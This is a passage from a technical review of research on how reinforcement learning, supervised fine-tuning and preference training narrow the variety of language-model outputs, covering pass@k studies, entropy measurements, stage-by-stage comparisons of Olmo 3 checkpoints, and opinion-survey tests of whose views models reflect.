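Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments all started from base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

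A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves the same 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 70% of the problems and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves 99.9% and the trained model still solves 70%.

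Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

One objection is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. The checker for a mathematics problem tests only the final answer, and answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model's answers vary more, so it could benefit more from luck.

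Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, they found valid reasoning from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six.

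These checks show that most of the base model's rare successes were genuine, but they don't confirm its lead, because the two models' counts differ by only one problem on each test. The coding results are better evidence. The base model also led at large k there, and a program that passes a full test suite is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling. This contradicts any claim that RLVR can never extend a model's abilities, but Yue and colleagues were writing about current methods and recommended more training themselves. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports, however, that after thousands of steps the gains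 from ProRL shrank and performance sometimes got worse. The company's next method, BroRL, samples more answers per prompt instead.

Sampling can't fully settle whether a strategy is new. If a base model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. A strategy that rare is new for practical purposes, because almost no user would see it. But training could have found it by amplifying something the base model already did occasionally.

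In mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested only models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and much stronger systems have since produced new mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI reported the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Narrowing in small models is therefore no evidence that trained models cannot find new results. The proof doesn't show that reward training preserves variety either, since a system can make a discovery with a narrow set of methods.

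### Raising entropy without raising the plateau

If low entropy stops a model from improving, raising entropy early in training should improve the final result. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* with three training runs of Qwen3-8B. The first used ordinary GRPO throughout. For the first 500 steps, the second added an entropy bonus to the training objective and the third added one to the reward. Both then switched to ordinary GRPO for another 500 steps.

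Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither improved final accuracy. After the switch, the two runs at first lagged behind the ordinary run, then returned to its trajectory.

The experiment rules out one simple hypothesis, that a period of extra exploration finds better strategies that the model then keeps. It doesn't test whether keeping entropy high throughout training would help, and with one run per condition it could miss a small effect. Jia and colleagues accept that entropy may still play a causal role in other interventions. The Skywork report provides evidence for controlling entropy. In its experiments, faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance, and an adaptive entropy bonus or a higher upper clipping limit improved the results.

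Jia and colleagues focus instead on how strongly training separates good answers from bad ones. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, this strength is the reward gap divided by β. They compared strengths of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy leveled off earlier at higher strengths, but the lowest gave worse final accuracy, so reducing the strength everywhere was not a solution.

Their method, reward budgeting, weakens it only on prompts the model already answers well. Each prompt has a total reward of 1, which the correct answers in a group share equally. If k of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets 1/k, and its advantage is 1/k minus the group average of 1/8. The table compares these advantages with GRPO's.

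| Correct answers out of eight | GRPO: correct, wrong | Reward budgeting: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.13, −0.13 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.02, −0.13 |

GRPO separates correct and wrong answers most strongly when a prompt is either very hard or nearly solved, while reward budgeting does so only when the prompt is hard. With groups of eight answers, Jia and colleagues' formula for the expected update implies that a small gain in success rate counts up to seven times as much on a prompt the model almost never solves as on one it almost always solves.

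Reward budgeting resembles fitness sharing, but it gives every correct answer in a group the same share, whatever method the answer uses. If three of eight answers are correct by one method, one is correct by another and the rest are wrong, the first method gets three times as much total credit as the second. Reward budgeting directs training towards hard problems, but it does nothing specific to protect a rare method.

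Jia and colleagues added reward budgeting to six training methods, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 points for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. In the Qwen runs, entropy was mostly lower with reward budgeting than without it, so the improvement did not require higher entropy. Without reward budgeting, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did slightly worse on Qwen3-8B than DAPO, the GRPO variant they modified. Cui and colleagues, however, had found clear gains over GRPO on other models.

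The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than the individual gains, which are uncertain because each method had one training run per model and three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. The paper also describes the Qwen scores as averages over eight responses per problem, but every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages.

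### What averaged curves can hide

Jia and colleagues also warn against judging the link between entropy and accuracy from averages over many runs. When they averaged 12 runs of the Llama model, accuracy levelled off as entropy fell, much as it did in Cui and colleagues' average over 11 models. But the curves for individual methods varied widely.

Suppose entropy levels off at step 200 and accuracy at step 800 in one run, and the reverse happens in another. When the two runs are averaged, entropy falls and accuracy rises quickly until step 200, then both change more slowly until they flatten at step 800. The averaged curves appear to move together, although entropy and accuracy levelled off 600 steps apart in each run.

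The warning applies more to the idea that all training follows one process, in which entropy runs out and learning stops, than to the entropy–accuracy law, which Cui and colleagues fitted separately for each model. *What Broke & Why* describes similar exceptions from practice. Some low-entropy runs were still improving, while in a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy rose and fell. In another run, Clip-Cov brought an early gain before the model's responses became much shorter.

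### Entropy in right and wrong answers

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on the same 8,000 problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on the smaller model and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy on the larger model. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet it reached 71.0% on MATH500 with the larger model, close to GRPO's 71.8%.

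Clip-Cov also had the most severe failure. Late in training, the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the model almost stopped giving final answers in the required format. Someone monitoring only entropy would not have identified this problem.

Yu and colleagues explain the mismatch by dividing entropy according to whether answers are correct. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the entropy over complete answers equals

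h(p) + p·H(correct) + (1 − p)·H(wrong),

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, and the other two terms measure variety among correct answers and among wrong ones. In the example with A, B and C, the total is 1.03, made up of 0.50 from h(p), 0.53 from the correct answers and nothing from the single wrong one. When training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, all the loss of entropy comes from the first term, and the contribution of the correct answers actually rises.

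Token entropy has a similar problem. For every method and both model sizes, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. The same was true when Yu and colleagues compared answers to the same question, although for GTPO the difference could have been due to chance. This gap between wrong and correct answers can by itself make entropy fall as accuracy rises. Suppose token entropy averages 0.6 in wrong answers and 0.3 in correct ones. Raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.36, even if the average within each group stays the same. Part of the entropy–accuracy law may reflect this increase in the share of correct answers.

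The trained models did lose some useful variety. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives rare ones less weight. The trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's number. GTPO kept the least at both model sizes and also had the lowest pass@64, so near-zero entropy may still be a useful warning. But these runs used one random seed, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. Later trials that directly count distinct strategies better test which methods preserve them.

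### From mathematics to viewpoints

Large-k results are hard to apply to opinions. Someone with a reliable checker can generate 128 solutions to a math problem and keep one that works, but no checker can pick the right answer to a contested political question, and hardly anyone would ask it 128 times. A minority view that appears once in 128 responses would count as something the model can still produce, but most users would never see it unless they asked for it.

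Some of the mechanisms probably carry over to training on people's preferences. The covariance formula holds for any reward, and the clipping effect appeared even with random rewards. An algorithm with the same clipping rule could therefore suppress rare tokens in preference training too. Whether that removes a viewpoint depends on the tokens' role in the text, since a rare token can begin a dissenting argument or just be an unusual synonym.

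Training on mathematics can also change the opinions a model expresses, because all prompts share the same weights. Accuracy, pass@k and entropy on mathematics problems don't measure how large this effect is or which views it favours, so researchers would have to ask the model contested questions before and after training.

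## Stage-by-stage measurements of released models

Most of the training experiments described so far tested reinforcement learning on its own, but developers usually apply SFT first, and often preference tuning too. If those earlier stages remove most of the variety, changing the reinforcement learning won't bring it back. Researchers test this by giving the same prompts to the versions of a model that some developers release after each stage.

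### Early evidence against RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both word sequences and embeddings. There was no meaningful difference in contradiction scores.

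Kirk and colleagues also took one summary per post and measured how much the summaries varied across posts. The RLHF model's summaries were still slightly less varied than the SFT model's, which suggests that RLHF gives a model a style that it uses whatever the subject. The reward model's preferences alone don't explain this. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, variety across posts stayed the same or rose on the first two measures.

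Raising the KL penalty coefficient β lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries, although a stronger penalty should have helped by holding the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. In theory, a large enough β reproduces the SFT model exactly, so these runs probably ended some way from the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models that followed general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, work poorly on long answers. They didn't measure the base model's variety, so SFT could have removed more than RLHF did. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, followed models through each stage of training and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of complete outputs.

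### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model, on 15 tasks that ranged from summaries and code to stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and applied four measures of diversity: distinct word sequences, average embedding distance, the Vendi score and the contradiction score.

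The versions belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million worked examples from just two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The third line, RL-Zero, consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

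The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, but wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the stories became more alike.

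SFT caused the largest loss in both lines, but the Instruct figure combines two rounds of SFT. The first round removed 62% of the base model's variety. The second, which used more varied data, restored 24 points, so SFT doesn't always reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of distinct sources matters, since a model that imitates two similar teachers can hardly be more varied than they are.

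Expressing losses as percentages of the base model's variety understates the effect of the later stages. The Instruct line had 62% left when DPO began and lost 23 points, more than a third of what remained. The Think line had 38% left and lost only about a tenth of it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little contrast to learn from in the Think line, because the preferred and rejected answers were already similar for that model.

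The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, the school-level word problems, DPO raised the Instruct line's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. That drop accounts for more than half of the line's average loss during reinforcement learning.

RL-Zero's 93% is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm, because these models also changed much less in other ways than the finished Think model did. A model that still behaves much like its base model will keep most of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On contested questions, a judge model preferred their answers to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 94% for Think.

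The study can't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data, because both change from one stage to the next. The Think and Instruct lines also began SFT from different models. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model with the same method and prompts, and vary only the number of teachers writing the answers.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about SFT with a wider range of models and without using embeddings. It ran 96 prompts, 20 times each, on the model from each stage of several open training pipelines, including that of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, and measured how closely the answers matched those of 105 other language models. In every pipeline with intermediate checkpoints, most of the narrowing occurred during SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little, and in one pipeline they moved the model slightly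 away from the common answers.

When asked to pick a word, the 32-billion-parameter base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, so its frequency in the data probably doesn't explain why it became the most common answer.

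Base models complete raw text, and *The One-Word Census* points out that part of the change at SFT comes from learning to answer at all. A base model may respond to a question with more questions or an unrelated passage, which an embedding measure counts as variety. Comparisons with a base model can therefore count the removal of text that no user wanted as diversity lost to SFT.

### How sampling settings can hide an answer

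Karouzos and colleagues sampled all 13 models at a temperature of 0.6. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. They also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest.

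These settings can exaggerate how much training has narrowed a model. Suppose a base model starts its answer with one of two tokens, at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.6, the second token still appears about 20% of the time. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the same temperature reduces the second token to 2.5%, and top-p sampling then removes it (assuming the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does). A researcher would never see the second token, although the trained model gives it a probability of 0.1.

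Karouzos and colleagues checked the effect of their settings only on the base model. Its embedding distance was 11% lower with their settings than with those its developers recommend, which is small compared with a loss of 62%. The example suggests that the effect on a trained model could be larger, so they should have checked the trained models too.

### Switching off written reasoning

Reasoning before answering might itself lead a model to the same conclusion every time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately by giving them an empty reasoning section. All their comparisons used only the final answers, so the figures don't measure whether the reasoning varied.

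On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes many value-laden questions, turning reasoning off in the finished Think model raised embedding distance from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. On GSM8K, the distance stayed at about 0.05, even though accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by turning reasoning off.

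They also write that variety did not recover on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. With reasoning turned off, embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose for both sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. For one of the news sets, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered variety was probably bad summaries. On value questions, turning reasoning off had little effect.

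### Removing mistakes or narrowing good answers

A fall in variety is harmless if it happens only because the model has stopped making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tested for this on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed the average embedding distance between all 16 answers to each prompt, then between the correct ones alone. If only the first distance falls, training has removed errors and left the correct answers as varied as before. If both fall by the same amount, the correct answers have become more alike.

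The table shows both distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
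| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their summary, Karouzos and colleagues report 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the mathematics tasks, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with their published averages, which imply 62% for the Instruct line and 65% for the Think line. The difference determines whether most of the loss on MBPP was harmless.

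A comparison of program structure supports the higher figure. Karouzos and colleagues parsed the correct programs into trees and measured the distance between them by how little they overlapped. On MBPP this distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the finished Instruct model and 0.59 in the finished Think model. On HumanEval it stayed at about 0.59 in the Instruct line and fell to 0.53 in the Think line.

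The HumanEval result is less certain than the others. The paper reports the base model's success rate as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The Instruct line's SFT data also contained long word sequences that cover 30% of the test's text, and a model that has seen solutions during training may repeat them.

In all six comparisons, a prompt counts towards the second distance only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's figure comes from prompts that were easier for it. If easy prompts allow fewer approaches than hard ones, the method underestimates how much training reduced the variety of correct answers.

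Karouzos and colleagues also connect variety to majority voting, which takes the most common of several final answers. With 16 answers, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 points to the Think model's 93%. They attribute the small gain to near-identical correct answers, but all correct solutions to a word problem end in the same number, so variety among them can't change the vote. Voting helps when a model makes many mistakes and those mistakes differ, and the Think model made few mistakes for voting to correct.

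HumanEval better illustrates what a model can lose through narrowing. With one attempt per problem, the finished Think model solved 87.7% of the problems and the finished Instruct model 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%, a difference of about four of the 164 problems.

### Counting the good and different outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined quality and variety in a single score. The study compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each of its 108 programming prompts described input data and asked for a function to process it, without saying what the function should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave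 identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed.

Embedding distance was lower in the preference-tuned models than in the SFT models, as in earlier studies. But all types of post-training raised the combined score above the base model's level, and reinforcement learning raised it well above SFT's. DPO's advantage over SFT on the programming prompts could have been due to chance.

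Among valid programs, Shypula and colleagues found more repetition from the preference-tuned models than from the SFT models. Suppose an SFT model and a preference-tuned model each write 32 programs. The SFT model produces 10 that work, which do 9 different things, while the preference-tuned model produces 24 that work, which do 15 different things. Someone who wants many usable programs is better off with the preference-tuned model, even though a larger share of its working programs are repeats.

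The formula for the programming score exaggerates this advantage. As printed in the paper, it counts a pair of programs as different if one works and the other doesn't. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1, while one that wrote 32 identical working programs would score zero. A model can therefore improve its score by going from almost no working programs to half, without producing any new ideas.

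The paper's other test, on 100 story prompts, doesn't have this problem. There the score for a pair of stories is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity),

with a language model judging both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT models. But the formula counts quality twice. If quality doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and the difference between stories halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the score still doubles, from 0.128 to 0.256. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much variety a reader would give up for better stories.

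The method is harder to apply to opinions, because no program can check whether an opinion is valid. If a judge model rated unusual views as low quality, a model that stopped expressing them would seem to have improved.

### Contested questions and longer answers

On PRISM, the finished Think and Instruct models both had 78% less variety than the base model, measured by embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's loss to its narrow data, arguing that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives these questions need. But the Instruct line lost just as much with a wider range of sources. Variety also fell by about 80% in both lines on one set of news summaries, so the loss wasn't specific to questions about values.

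On PRISM, the base model had a contradiction score of 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, or whether any did.

Longer, two-sided answers could explain some of the fall. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. They used 434 controversial questions that could be answered yes or no, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and sampled five responses to each. GPT-4 sorted the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

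Most of the base model's responses gave one side. The chat model shifted strongly towards "both", so each reader sees more views, but its stance varied less from one response to the next. Lake and colleagues describe this shift as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism. The chat model's responses were also longer, averaging 412 words against 37 for the base model.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether alignment had removed useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's responses was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. Responses with new content tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly covered the same content as the chat model's answer. They conclude that alignment removed little of value.

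GPT-4 has gone through alignment training itself, so as a judge it may rate a view as unhelpful because assistants seldom express it. The label "both" is also coarse, since it can cover a response that gives one side five paragraphs and the other a single dismissive sentence. A third position has no label of its own. Lake and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

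Karouzos and colleagues write that their split between mistakes and correct answers settles the disagreement with Lake and colleagues, with each side right on some tasks. But the split covers only mathematics, code and format instructions, while Lake and colleagues studied open questions and controversies. A 78% fall on PRISM could occur because the model started to put the same several views into every answer or because it dropped all views but one. To tell which, researchers would have to count the views inside each response as well as compare the responses.

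Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model could reproduce the chat model's answers. They gave it example answers from the chat model and a short summary of the chat model's answer to the question. The best of the base model's five attempts resembled the chat model's answer almost as closely as the chat model's answers resembled one another. With enough hints, a base model can therefore behave like an assistant. They didn't test whether the chat model can still give the one-sided answers that the base model gave, which matters more for pluralism.

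### Conceptual diversity in simulated populations

Varied answers can come from a population with different outlooks or from a single outlook with a lot of randomness. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, designed a test that distinguishes the two. Earlier experimenters had asked each person twice which colour they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each person's two choices for a word were closer to each other than to other people's choices, so individuals had associations of their own.

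Murthy and colleagues tested language models with 7 billion parameters on 199 of these words, simulating 150 people per model. Some simulated people differed only through random sampling, at the usual temperature or a higher one. Others had a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. A population has conceptual diversity if two answers from different people differ more often than two answers from the same person. If every simulated person picks blue half the time and red half the time, the answers vary widely but the population has no conceptual diversity. If half of the people always pick blue and the others always pick red, the overall proportions are the same, but the population does have conceptual diversity.

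The second task was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each. For people, this probability averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

No language model came close to human diversity. Murthy and colleagues also compared five pairs of models, where only one model in each pair had been trained with RLHF or a variant that uses AI feedback. The aligned model was generally less diverse. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that an RLHF model's summaries varied less than those of the SFT model it was trained from, and extends the comparison to a measure that random noise can't easily inflate.

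The pairs don't isolate a single training stage, however. One compares a base model with a finished chat model, so it combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. Another compares Mistral's instruction-tuned model with Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained from the same base, so the two also differ in developer and data.

The personas are also a mild test of steerability, since a model that could adopt them fully might produce 150 distinct individuals. But it is hard to predict the colour a person associates with "obligation" from their age, occupation and home town, so a model could fail to vary its colours across personas and still represent the same people's political or moral views quite accurately.

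## Opinion surveys and viewpoint tests given to models

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to the value-laden prompts in PRISM became much more alike during post-training, but the embedding distances they measured can't show whose views disappeared. Opinion surveys can help because pollsters have already recorded which answers people choose and which groups those people belong to.

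### From a survey question to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of US adults. Each prompt lists a question and its options, labelled A, B, C and so on. The researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token, so they don't need to sample answers.

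On the Pew question about the priority of education spending, a model might, for example, give the four answer letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.80, gives 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%.

Santurkar and colleagues compare this distribution with the public's by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Moving someone from "top priority" to "should not do it" counts as three steps, whereas total variation distance treats all changes of option alike. Turning the public's answers into the model's requires moving 21% of people across the boundary between the top two options, 6% across the next and 3% across the last, an average of 0.30 steps per person. The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so the alignment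 score is 1 − 0.30/3, or 0.90.

| Answers | Top priority | Important | Lower priority | Should not do it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 53.8% | 34.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Model in the example | 75% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Majority answer every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Shifted towards less spending | 13% | 60% | 17% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Equal chance of each option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.71 |

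A model that always gives the majority answer, and so has lost all the public's variety, can get the same score as one with almost exactly the public's spread of views around a different average. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) therefore argues for measuring a model's central position and the span of its views separately. Random answers score 0.71, so even a fairly high score can mean little.

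### Whose views human feedback favoured in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with 60 demographic groups. The table shows some of the scores for two pairs of models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The second model in each pair was trained partly with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
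| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's model moved away from every group in the table, but about twice as far from very conservative people as from very liberal ones. This suggests both a narrower spread and a different average. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, while actual Democrats were far less uniform. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates without the disagreement within those groups. AI21's model changed much less. Its score fell slightly for conservatives and hardly moved for liberals, so human feedback does not always cause a collapse.

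All nine models were poor matches for the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI had recruited almost nobody over 65 to give feedback on its earlier InstructGPT models, which may have contributed. But the base models also matched these groups poorly, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

*POW* (2025) later also found a political lean, towards left and liberal policies, using writing tasks that bring out models' political positions indirectly. Models rarely expressed extreme authoritarian positions or right-liberal ones, which combine free markets with personal freedom. The range of positions differed between providers, so a single description of models' political views would be misleading.

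Closely matching public opinion also doesn't make a model a substitute for survey respondents. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that how well a model reproduced the public's answers did not indicate whether its answers would change as people's do when a question is reworded.

### Steering by party and country

Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which group to answer for. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but only modestly, and the gaps between well and poorly represented groups remained. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports larger gains from adding examples of the group's opinions to the prompt.

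Their method labels statements about a group's views without needing survey answers. A base model receives statements such as "most Republicans would say that men and women differ in their approach to parenting", each randomly labelled true or false. A search then changes the labels until each is as predictable as possible from the others. The chat model then uses the labelled statements as examples when it judges new statements about the same group.

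With these examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.9% for US political affiliations and from 63.9% to 71.7% for 13 countries. Examples with labels from the actual surveys did no better. Among the countries, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

This is progress on steering, but the test counts an answer as correct if it matches the group's most common response, so a model that treated all Republicans as identical could get a perfect score. The test can't show whether steering recovers disagreement within a group, which was the main thing text-davinci-003 had lost.

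The same limit affects a comparison of base and post-trained models. Mahbub and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap for the claim that base models reflect human values across countries better than post-trained ones. But in their own test without examples, the base model scored 54.3% and the chat model 63.9%, and the chat model led in all four parts of the data. The result doesn't refute the claim, because the task rewards following instructions and predicting majorities, and a base model with a more realistic spread of opinion could still do badly on it. However, the usual statement that base models represent countries better is incomplete without saying how representation is measured.

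### Values in everyday answers

Few people ask chatbots survey questions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for values in answers to ordinary requests, such as those for travel recommendations or help with writing. In their example, a chatbot answering someone struggling with a loss could point to the support of the person's faith or offer a secular reminder that healing takes time.

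They used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, a balanced one, and a default response from Llama 3.3. Zhang and colleagues scored traditional or survival choices as 0, balanced ones as 0.5, and secular-rational or self-expression choices as 1, then averaged each person's scores. A judge model scored answers from 21 language models on the same scale.

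In every country, people's averages centred near the balanced response, and many people fell in each of the four quadrants. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

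The difference in averages is convincing, but the survey probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. Each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension, while each model's average covered about 21. Someone who picked among the three written responses at random would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so chance alone spreads out people's scores. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama response, which removed many cases in which people liked what a model normally writes.

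The models could still produce the missing answers when prompted differently. In sets of four independently sampled responses, one expressing traditional values appeared on average 15% of the time, and one expressing survival values 30%. Asking a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since it varies the wording but not necessarily the values.

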